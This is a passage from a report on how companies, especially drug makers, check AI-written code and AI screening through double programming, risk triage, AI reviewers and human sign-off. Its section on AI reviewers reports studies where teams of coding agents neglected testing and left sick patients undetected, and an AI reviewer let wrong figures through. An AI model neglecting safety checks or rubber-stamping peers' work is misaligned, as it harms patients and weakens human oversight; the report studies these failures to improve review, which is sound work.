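Another team at Merck leaves similar steps to people. Xia and Du (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Framework for ADaM Standardization*, use a GPT model to convert analysis programs from acquired studies into Merck's format, a job that can take several weeks for about twelve datasets. They rule out full autonomy because a single invented derivation or omitted variable would be unacceptable in a trial. Fixed rules correct the model's predictable syntax errors. Statisticians decide questions such as how the analysis should handle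 patients who leave the trial early, and senior programmers review the converted code and approve the final version.

### Comparing new code with an old program

When a sponsor replaces existing software, the old program can serve as the independent check, as it could for the code translation that Fakhouri discussed. In *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026), Jaime Yan, who also co-wrote the Merck study, worked with a SAS library of 558 components and 372,698 lines that a company had built over about 15 years. Yan mainly wrapped the library in a new layer that makes its output readable by other software, including AI. Companies can also replace old components with a new core of 28,340 lines. Yan doesn't say that AI wrote this core, so the results concern the method of comparison more than AI-written code.

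Yan ran old and new versions of 14 reports on data from a real late-stage trial and compared them cell by cell. On average, 82.7% of the cells matched, and individual reports ranged from 44.9% to 99.2%. Eleven of the 14 reached the 80% target, up from eight before a round of 72 fixes. Yan says the other three fell short because their table layout is different, and that their calculated values are correct.

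An 80% match may be a reasonable milestone for a migration project, but it would be a poor reason to stop checking. In a report with 1,000 cells, 200 could still differ, and someone would have to establish that each difference was only a matter of layout or rounding. A second test found a perfect match on all 4,764 cells of five public reports, but it compared the framework's output with its own earlier output, which Yan had verified against published summary figures. The result therefore mainly shows that the software produces consistent output. Only 19 of the library's 365 mapped entries went through the full comparison on either set of data.

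Still, an old program has an advantage over a second copy of Claude as a check, because people wrote it long before coding agents existed and years of use have exposed many of its faults. If a sponsor has an AI translate a library of such programs, mismatches with the old output should reveal most of the AI's misreadings. The comparison can't reveal errors that the AI copied from the old code, and a new trial with a new kind of endpoint has no old program to compare with.

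### Which analyses keep two programmers

Sponsors can do much less checking, even without AI, by reserving double programming for the most important analyses. Maripally's *From Automation to Audit-Readiness* describes an approach that keeps full independent programming for the main efficacy and key safety results. Medium-risk outputs get a structured peer review with automated tests, and low-risk ones rely mainly on automation.

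Finnemeyer and Phares rate each dataset and table on two scales, the likelihood of a programming error and the severity of its consequences. A simple list of patients' past illnesses scores low on both, while the dataset of patient characteristics scores high because its derivations are complex and every safety and efficacy result depends on it. Finnemeyer and Phares would concentrate double programming on outputs that score high on both scales. This advice is at least a decade old, but most companies haven't followed it. In the working group's internal survey, respondents consistently used full double programming for all standardised datasets, and one approach to tables involved three separate programs.

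The Merck router mainly covers the likelihood of an error. Yan and Zhang recommend starting with time-to-event data because Claude matched every value in that dataset. But in many cancer trials the main result is a time to event, such as how long patients survive, and Finnemeyer and Phares rate these datasets as likely to contain errors. Matching every value in 254 records from one well-specified trial is not a good reason to move a main result out of the highest tier.

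As a rough example, suppose a trial has 200 outputs, 40 of them high-risk, and a second programmer needs six hours per output. Double programming everything would take 1,200 hours. If the sponsor double programmed only the 40 high-risk outputs and had someone spend an hour reviewing each of the others, the total would fall to 400 hours. If Claude wrote check programs for those other 160 outputs and a person spent 15 minutes reviewing each, the total would be 280 hours, plus time to investigate mismatches.

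In this example, the risk tiers save 800 hours and Claude saves at most another 120. The sponsor might do better to keep the hour of human review and add Claude's check program to it. The 160 outputs would then still get a second calculation, and the reviewer could spend the hour on the places where the two programs disagree.

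## Ranking AI-written code by risk before human review

A clinical trial has perhaps 200 outputs, so people can rate the risk of each one by hand. A company whose coding agents submit hundreds of changes a week needs software to do this. The software scores each change using signals such as how many files it touches, how often those files have caused trouble before, and whether the code belongs to a critical service. The score is usually an estimate of how likely the change is to cause a failure. Changes that score above a threshold go to a person, ideally someone who knows that part of the code. The rest go ahead after automatic checks. People then review a random sample of these, because waiting for failures would miss some defects and reveal the others too late.

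The signals that are easiest to collect can be poor predictors of danger. In the vaccine warehouse, raising the permitted time outside 2 to 8 °C from 30 to 45 minutes alters only two characters in one file, but it could spoil vaccine. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) uses the size of a change and the types of file in it to predict how many comments and reviews an agent's work will attract. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that information available at submission gives an early idea of the workload but doesn't fully explain it. It recommends using such signals for triage and warns against using them to decide automatically whether to accept a change. Both models could help a manager plan reviewers' time, but a change that needs little discussion can still be dangerous.

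Triage can also work inside a single change. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 practitioners, mostly software developers, seven of whom returned to sketch a better review tool. Their main complaint was that an agent presents every line with the same confidence, so they have to read all of it. The resulting design shows the reviewer an overview of the change, then a risk rating for each file and line, and finally the smallest pieces that can be applied separately. An AI "judge" marks possible problems with traffic lights. In a survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort. They had watched an animated demonstration and nobody timed a review, so this is a forecast. (The researchers had discarded another 54 responses as AI-generated.)

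The workshop participants wanted to rate lines as riskier if developers had rarely changed them. That could work in an old program, but a function that an agent just wrote has no change history. A drug company has a better signal in its traceability matrix, which links code to requirements. If the company has rated the requirement for adding up excursions as high-risk, any change to the code behind that requirement can go to a human reviewer regardless of the change's risk score.

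### Meta's risk score

Meta has published unusually detailed figures on ranking code changes by risk. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk score that Meta used during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it restricts changes to its systems. Meta aimed to hold back only the changes most likely to cause a severe fault for users.

The version in use at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a dozen signals chosen from nearly 100, including the number of files changed, the author's experience with those files and past faults linked to them. On historical data, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of severe faults, holding back 10% would have caught 27.9%, and holding back half would have caught 84.6%. The model couldn't read code, so it might flag a change that only added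 comments because the file had caused a fault before. A language model that Meta trained on past changes and their outcomes would have caught about 26%, 42% and 89% of severe faults at the same three levels, based on the improvements that Abreu and colleagues report.

Meta has since used the language model more widely. Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools and said that during one sensitive period in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would previously have blocked. It described the effect on its services as minimal but did not report the number of incidents.

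*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. The trial assigned an additional expert reviewer to about half of them. Code authors who tried to proceed without resolving the warning saw a message that they could bypass by giving a reason. In the treatment group, reviewers wrote 6% more comments than in the control group, code authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Active reviewing time rose by only 1%.

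These results are encouraging, but the trial did not count incidents. Authors could see the score and were rewarded for lowering it, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer change. The trial also added human review to risky changes, so it can't show whether a company can safely remove review from the others.

Meta has done that too. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that can approve changes and put them into the product without human review. An AI-written change usually has to pass several barriers:

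- It comes from an approved source. Many AI-written changes come from a runbook, a fixed set of instructions for one type of task. Each runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts, meaning changes that developers later had to undo.
- It doesn't touch excluded code.
- Its risk score is low enough. Runbooks with a strong record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, while other AI sources generally have to be in the safest 20%.
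- An AI reviewer reads the code, places every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person. Approved changes wait for a set period during which people can still reject them. Meta lets each part of the company choose its own thresholds. One part has effectively switched off the risk score for AI-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

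By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR selects the changes least likely to fail, which would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too. A fair test would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to people, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody did this. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is useful evidence, though it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

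The time savings are also hard to interpret. The study reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. It also reports that the median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Much of that time is waiting, so the figure doesn't measure how many hours of human work Meta saved.

RADAR, Meta's most automated review system, excludes code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. People always review that code. The exclusion matters to drug companies because this is the code that most resembles GxP software. Most of the evidence on triage comes from unregulated products, whose makers can often undo a bad change within minutes. A vaccine maker can restore the old version of its temperature function just as quickly, but by then patients may have received vaccine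 that the faulty version failed to flag.

### Hours saved and defects missed

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 50 of which are defective, and a person needs half an hour to review each change. Reviewing everything takes 500 hours. If triage sends 200 changes to people, including 49 of the defective ones, review takes 100 hours and one defective change goes ahead without human review.

The company doesn't know that there is only one. To check, it can review 300 of the other 800 changes, chosen at random, which takes another 150 hours. If the reviewers find no defects, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unread changes are defective. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of picking 300 good changes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The total review time is then 250 hours, half the original total.

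One per cent of 800 is eight changes, but the exact limit is six because the sample covers more than a third of the group. A clean sample is therefore consistent with a ranking that missed one of 50 defective changes or six of 55. The sample also has a 37.5% chance of including the one defective change, which would raise the limit from six to ten.

The example assumes an excellent ranking, with 98% of the defects in the riskiest 20% of changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports real results from Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of changes historically caused incidents. The paper's model flagged 78.8% of the changes that caused incidents, and 92.6% of its flags were correct. The table applies the published rates from Prime Video and Meta to the same 1,000 changes, counting incidents as defects.

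| Ranking | Changes sent to people | Defective changes sent | Defective changes left unread | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of 20% | 200 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| The example above | 200 | 49 | 1 | 100 |
| Meta's 2024 language model, riskiest 10% | 100 | 21 | 29 | 50 |
| The same model, riskiest 50% | 500 | 44 | 6 | 250 |
| Prime Video's model | 43 | 39 | 11 | 21 |

Prime Video's figures come from past data, and the team had not yet tried the model during live events. The share of correct flags also depends on how common incidents were in the test data, so the model might flag more harmless changes in practice. Meta's score has probably improved since 2024. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents, which would still leave 20 of the 50 unread.

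A sample of 300 would usually reveal that rankings like these miss defects. If 11 of the 957 changes that reviewers would skip under Prime Video's model were defective, the sample would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. A sample of this size is much less useful for proving that a very good ranking is as good as it seems.

The example also assumes that reviewers catch every defect in the changes they read. If they caught only 80%, reviewing all 1,000 changes would miss 10 defects, and triage would miss about 11, including 10 in changes a person had reviewed. Triage would then add less than one missed defect on average, so the company would gain more from better reviews than from a better ranking. If reviewers spent an hour on each of the 200 changes and this raised their detection rate to 90%, they would miss about six defects, fewer than with full review, in 200 hours instead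 of 500. Reviewers can also overlook defects in the sample, so at 80% detection, a clean sample of 300 shows only that fewer than about 1.25% of the unread changes are defective.

Sampling takes less time relative to full review as the number of changes grows. With 10,000 changes, full review would take 5,000 hours, while triage at the same rate would take 1,000 and the sample would still take 150. But the company may need a limit lower than 1%, since one defect in the temperature function could affect dozens of batches. To show that fewer than 0.1% of unread changes are defective, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no defects. A small company could collect that many reviews over several years, but only if the agent, the ranking model and the kind of code stayed much the same, which is unlikely.

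Triage and sampling would also save regulated companies a smaller share of their time. If approving a change and keeping its records takes 15 minutes whether or not anyone reads the code, that work takes 250 hours for 1,000 changes. Triage and sampling would then cut the total from 750 hours to 500, a saving of one third instead of half.

### Measuring the miss rate

Reviewing a sample of unread changes shows what share of them is defective. But the miss rate is the share of all defective changes that triage failed to send to a person. To measure it, people have to judge changes from above and below the triage threshold without knowing how triage rated them.

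Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen 6,942 titles and abstracts for a literature review on improving the quality of AI-written code. The method would be the same for code changes. Claude had instructions to let doubtful papers through, and it sent 1,242 forward. An engineer who couldn't see Claude's decisions then judged a random sample of 322. Claude had excluded two of the 53 papers the engineer considered relevant, a miss rate of 3.8%.

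With only 53 relevant papers, the estimate is very imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 13%. At those rates, a company with 50 defective changes would leave between almost none and six or seven of them unread.

Narrowing the estimated range for triage's miss rate takes a lot of review time. To show that triage misses fewer than 5% of defective changes, a company needs about 60 known defective changes and no misses. If one change in 20 is defective, people have to review about 1,200 changes to find that many, which takes 600 hours at half an hour each. Planting defects takes less time, but planted defects may be easier to spot than real ones. They also wouldn't affect a ranking based on file history and the author's experience.

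The study also shows why the judge should not see the AI's decision. Kadam reviewed the model's decisions on titles and abstracts and overturned none of them, while the engineer disagreed with 8.6% of those in the sample. The engineer may often have been wrong, but a company that asks reviewers to confirm a ranking they can already see will probably underestimate how often the ranking misses risky code.

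A company could get a better measurement by running triage silently for a few months while people still review every change. It would save no review time in those months, but it would learn how many of the defects its reviewers found were in changes that triage would have let through. Prime Video's team planned such a silent trial as its next step.

### Review of AI-written code in 2026

Few researchers have directly measured how long people spend reviewing AI-written code and how many defects they miss. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still left it to future studies to link evidence from reviews to later defects.

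*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed account of a single company, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software firm whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and each reviewer was handling twice as many as before. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

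The share of changes that received at least one comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half of all changes. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, so most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. A company that introduces triage should therefore also check how people review the changes it still sends them.

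The share of changes that developers had to revert did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews may have been catching few serious defects, or these measures may overlook most defects. He and colleagues warn that the measures don't capture incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The result also doesn't show how well triage works, because human review seems to have fallen as a result of workload rather than a risk ranking.

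*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI authorship, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that AI had helped to write. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Comments per thousand lines also declined, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention to each line.

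### AI reviewers of AI-written code

The company in the study by He and colleagues filled much of the gap with AI reviewers, and RADAR uses one to make the final decision. An AI reviewer that only advises people wastes their time when it is wrong, but one that decides which changes skip human review lets defects through.

Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) built an advisory tool for Java code at Ericsson, the telecoms company, and describe it in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*. The tool finds the lines a developer has changed, extracts the complete function around them, and prompts a language model to write a short critique. Nine developers used it for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. In a separate survey, experts made ten negative comments about its reviews and six positive ones.

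The researchers also planted bugs, which they describe as relatively easy to catch, in 15 pieces of code, and the model found them all. With a sample this small, that result is still compatible with missing up to 18% of similar bugs. The tool relied on models such as Llama 2, which were already old in 2025, so current ones would probably write better reviews. But a model that is given one function at a time cannot detect that another function depends on the behaviour being changed.

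*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if code was correct, using 492 short AI-written Python programs, 258 of them incorrect. GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the 492 programs correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%, while rejecting every program would have scored 52%. GPT-4o also rejected 58% of a second set of 164 programs that were all correct. If a company sent every program GPT-4o rejected to human reviewers, they would spend much of their time on good code. Both models did worse without a description of the problem, so an AI reviewer should have the requirement as well as the code.

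These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but the process Cihan and colleagues propose is still relevant. An AI reviews every change, the change's author makes corrections, and a named person, the "Review Responsible", decides whether the AI's review is enough or people must review the code too. This keeps someone accountable for each decision to skip human review. However, that person would have to look at every change, and a convincing AI review gives them little reason to open the code.

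AI reviewers can also create work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human suggestions did. Someone has to assess the suggestions that aren't adopted, and in a validated system every adopted suggestion is another change to test and document.

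When the author and the reviewer are both language models, they may also share the same misunderstanding, as copies of one model often did in the experiments on double programming. Telling the reviewer that the author is reliable can make this worse. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer was told that the AI drafting a document was more reliable than it was. The reviewer saved time but let wrong figures through to the client. A company that relaxes its checks for agents with a good record, as Meta does, could use the record to set the threshold without telling the AI reviewer about it.

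Adding more AI reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, whose members all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

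With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of agents than for programs written by a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. The researchers then added reviewers in three ways: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

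Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation held up less well in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender.

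The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The researchers tested only Claude models, and in most runs they measured how agents handled conflicting goals rather than how well they found ordinary coding errors.

Still, the vaccine warehouse's missing sensor readings could go unnoticed in the same way. If one agent's code drops readings and another's assumes that none are missing, two AI reviewers could approve the parts separately, and triage could give both a low risk score. Teams should therefore test the complete function after every group of changes, including changes that triage exempted from human review.

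## AI screening in batch release, deviation handling and regulatory writing

Meta's RADAR system lets some code changes through without human review. In drug companies, AI more often makes a first pass over every item, and a person then approves the result. A person approving work in batch release, deviation handling or regulatory writing is in much the same position as an engineer who receives a finished function and a summary of it from an AI agent, even though the work doesn't involve code.

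### Batch release

Before a batch of vaccine leaves the factory, reviewers confirm that the company made, tested and documented it correctly. Much of this work is searching, because laboratory results, deviations and serial numbers often sit in separate systems. In *Autonomous Batch Disposition*, a post on the blog of ISPE, which publishes the GAMP guides, Kar proposes bringing the evidence together on one screen and having software check it before the reviewers do.

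The bottom layer is a set of fixed rules that check, for example, whether a required certificate is present, whether the batch has an open critical deviation, and whether its materials are approved for the destination country. These rules give the same answer every time, so a company can validate them like any other program. Above them, a risk score puts the most worrying batches and problems first on the reviewer's list. The AI layer sits above the score. It summarises the records, drafts an account of the batch, groups related deviations and points out what has changed since the last released batch.

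The reviewer confirms the facts, judges the remaining risk and decides whether to release the batch. Kar proposes that every AI statement cite its source record and that the system log whether the reviewer accepted, edited or rejected it. Kar's post has no measured results. SAP, a business software company, sells a narrower version in which AI reads the documents attached to release checks. SAP advertises "up to 60%" higher productivity for Qualified Persons, who no longer need to search long documents but still make the final decision. That figure is the vendor's best case and doesn't measure how many problems the Qualified Person misses.

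A company could use such a system to replace the first of two people who review each batch record in turn. Every record would still be signed, but the effect on safety would depend on what the remaining reviewer reads. Suppose 1,000 batch records each contain one problem, and each human reviewer misses 10% of problems independently of the other. Two reviewers together miss 10 problems. If the software misses 5% and the remaining reviewer still reads every record in full, only 5 problems get past both. If the reviewer looks only at what the software flags, they never see the 50 problems it missed and overlook 95 of the other 950, so 145 problems get through.

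US drug rules limit this kind of saving. The provision that lets equipment replace one of two checkers does not cover the quality unit's review of batch records, so the company must keep that review even if it drops an earlier one.

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence on replacing one of two readers, because two radiologists often read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes two earlier evaluations. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced the second radiologist and the programme found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases went to arbitration because the readers disagreed. In the other evaluation, AI halved the number of first readings done by people, but total human readings fell by only 41%, and arbitration rose by 11%.

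In the study's own experiment, the AI read first and a radiologist read second. The AI detected cancer as well as a human first reader but raised more false alarms, and final decisions were 80.8% accurate, compared with 85.0% when a person read first. The second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a colleague, so they were not simply deferring to it, although they also dismissed a few cancers it had correctly flagged.

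Code review could use the same two layers, with tests and coding-standard checks at the bottom and an AI summary on top. But a batch record has a known list of contents, so a simple rule can detect a missing certificate. The only comparable list for a program is its specification, so neither layer can be relied on to flag a case the specification omits, such as the silent sensor.

### The deviation classifier

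A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or limit, such as a refrigerator that was too warm or a missing label. The company rates the risk of each deviation, and the rating influences how much the company does in response. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari explains how the classifier mentioned earlier came to underrate one site's deviations. The tool, which belonged to one of Bhandari's clients, proposed a rating and corrective actions based on the incident report and a few follow-up questions to the person who filed it. The quality team approved each rating.

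During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site and found that one site had never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but not on data from this site, which packaged them. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the model rated the event low or at most medium, although some of the events should have been rated high.

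The approvers saw one report at a time. Many deviations are medium or low risk, so neither rating looked strange on its own. The evidence of the fault was that no deviations were rated high. If one deviation in five is high-risk at comparable sites, the chance of 14 in a row without a high rating is about 4%, and the chance of 60 in a row is about one in 650,000. A reviewer who reads the reports one by one, mixed with those from other sites, will not see that run.

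Counting how often reviewers approved the AI's ratings would only have made the classifier look accurate, because the people who could have marked those ratings as wrong were accepting them.

Trend review has limits. A packaging site may have fewer serious events than a sterile one, so the company can use an unusual pattern only to decide where to look, and someone still has to read the reports. Building up enough results also takes time, and meanwhile the company may do too little about serious deviations. Comparing sites wouldn't reveal the problem if the model underrated one event in ten at every site. The client therefore now also requires a formal change and an assessment before using the model at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

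This applies directly to ranking AI-written code by risk. A model trained on billing software might rely on words like "payment" and rate every change to the vaccine warehouse's software as low-risk. An engineer asked to confirm one of those ratings could easily agree, especially if the change is small. The company should compare ratings across systems and require an assessment before it uses the ranking on a new kind of code. It can also look for patterns in the code itself. Treating missing data as normal may be defensible in one function, but if an agent has done it in thirty, someone should ask why.

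### Drafting regulatory documents

Before testing a new drug in people in the United States, a company sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, which includes summaries of its laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI drafting tool on two past applications from the drug maker Takeda. Some of the researchers worked for Takeda and the others for Weave, which sells the tool.

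The tool drafted the summaries for the first application in 3.7 hours, from 61 reports totalling 18,870 pages. The second took 2.6 hours, from 58 reports totalling 11,425 pages. Eser and colleagues timed the tool but relied on experienced writers' estimate of about 100 hours for a person, which gives a reduction of roughly 97%.

An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts against a detailed list of criteria. The first received 69.6% of the possible points and the second 77.9%. Scores for correctness were above 89% throughout. The drafts scored much lower for emphasising important findings, where the first toxicology summary received 6.7%. They were also three to five times as long as documents written by experts.

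The errors included an effect that began after 7 hours in the source but 11 in the draft, a decrease reported as an increase, and claims that an effect grew with the dose when it didn't. About 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design.

The study reports no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition. Its two examples of a critical error are assigning a wrong "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose that causes no observed harm) and omitting a mandatory analysis of the dose formulation. The expert review found that the tool had assigned such levels to test-tube studies, where they don't apply, and had omitted the formulation analysis every time it was required.

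Nobody measured how long it would take to check the drafts and make them fit to submit. Eser and colleagues suggest AI would keep its advantage after several rounds of revision, but they didn't test this. If the first draft needed 40 hours more revision than a human draft, the saving would fall from 96% to 56%. The estimate that 10–25% of the content needed revision may also be too low, since 70–80% of cases needed shortening and 60–70% needed reordering. The tool ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and current models would probably write better drafts, but researchers would still need to measure how long those drafts take to check and revise.

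A reviewer who receives a finished summary hasn't read the source reports, as someone writing it by hand would have, and may not know that an analysis is missing. An engineer reviewing code they didn't write has the same problem. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, likewise warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

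Evidence is mixed on whether AI drafts save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the work had become lighter. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations, editing AI replies may take doctors longer than writing their own.

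Software validation documents are the closest equivalent to regulatory writing. In Pharmaceutical Online's *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems*, Louie Rayal, a compliance executive at the drug maker GSK, suggests using AI to shorten narrative documents that repeat what is in test scripts and traceability records. A company would still keep its risk assessments, test results, approvals and traceability. This could save reviewers more time than faster drafting would, because they wouldn't have to check text that the company no longer produces.

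### Whether reviewers notice the errors

Most experiments on people who work with AI advice come from medicine. In an influential earlier one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

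Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with wrong advice was probably larger. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because both groups had the training, the trial can't show how much worse untrained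 doctors would have done.

Quality reviewers approve finished documents, so their work is closer to auditing clinical notes than to diagnosing patients. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied ten licensed therapists who audit mental health notes against 13 criteria. Partway through 2025, the therapists' employer began showing them a pass or fail recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4 for each criterion, with reasons. Average review time fell only from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes.

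The auditors' judgements shifted more than their speed. The average pass rate rose by about 2%, but pass rates for individual auditors and criteria rose or fell by as much as 35%. The largest shifts were on criteria where the auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. They may have been deferring to it, or it may have helped them find evidence they used to overlook. McLeod and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody independently judged whether the notes met the criteria.

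*Counting the Bandages* proposes a useful measure for interpreting such results, the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved divided by the number of additional errors that get through. The auditors saved about 71 minutes per 100 notes. If the AI's influence caused one additional wrong judgement per 100 notes, the tool would save time overall only if dealing with that error later took less than 71 minutes. A wrongly rated deviation at a drug company could easily take longer.

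AI screening can also help reviewers catch more errors in less time. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists review 213 hospital prescriptions, 62 of which were inappropriate. Each prescription went to one pharmacist without AI and to the other with it. The pharmacists missed 28 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions without AI and one with it, and the average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. Each alert came with supporting text from the drug's package insert, so the pharmacists could check the alert quickly.

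On its own, the AI flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 acceptable ones. When the pharmacists made the decisions with the AI's help, they raised only five false alarms but missed one inappropriate prescription, which a pharmacist must have cleared despite the AI's alert. The pharmacists were good at rejecting false alarms, but Liu and colleagues couldn't test whether they would have noticed a problem the AI hadn't flagged, because it overlooked nothing in this sample. Noticing an unflagged problem is the harder task, and the more important one when a batch reviewer or an engineer sees only the exceptions.

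### What a signature is worth

Kar and Rayal insist that people remain accountable for the decision when AI prepares the evidence. A signature partly achieves this by identifying someone who had the authority to refuse and who can be asked why they didn't. Knowing this may make the signer more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors.

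A Qualified Person who certifies a batch of vaccine relies on laboratory staff and reviewers and doesn't repeat their work. This is sound because someone lower down has read the records. The practice is a weaker defence of a thin final check if AI replaces the first reader and the second reads its summary. The signature may then be the only human contribution left, and the signer may have no way of knowing what the summary omits.

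Signatures gave little assurance in the case of the deviation classifier. The quality team was formally accountable for every rating, but the fault was not visible in any single one, and blaming the approvers would not have protected patients. Only someone with access to all the ratings could have found the fault, so the company should make a named person responsible for the trend review, in addition to those who sign individual results.

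The best reply to these doubts is that companies can test and improve review rather than assume it works, for example by giving reviewers better signals about which results need attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors with AI training in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. A green light on a wrong answer could also make matters worse.

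The design of the approval screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A system that lets reviewers accept a rating with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it therefore encourages them to accept. Asking for a short reason in both cases would be fairer, although it would use up some of the time saved.

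Tests with planted errors, like those suggested earlier for code reviewers, give results that depend on which errors the company plants. In the experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught one kind of planted error 89% of the time and the other kinds 44–67% of the time. A drug company should base its tests on mistakes that reviewers have missed before, including omissions, and plant them in copies of records so that they can't affect a real batch.

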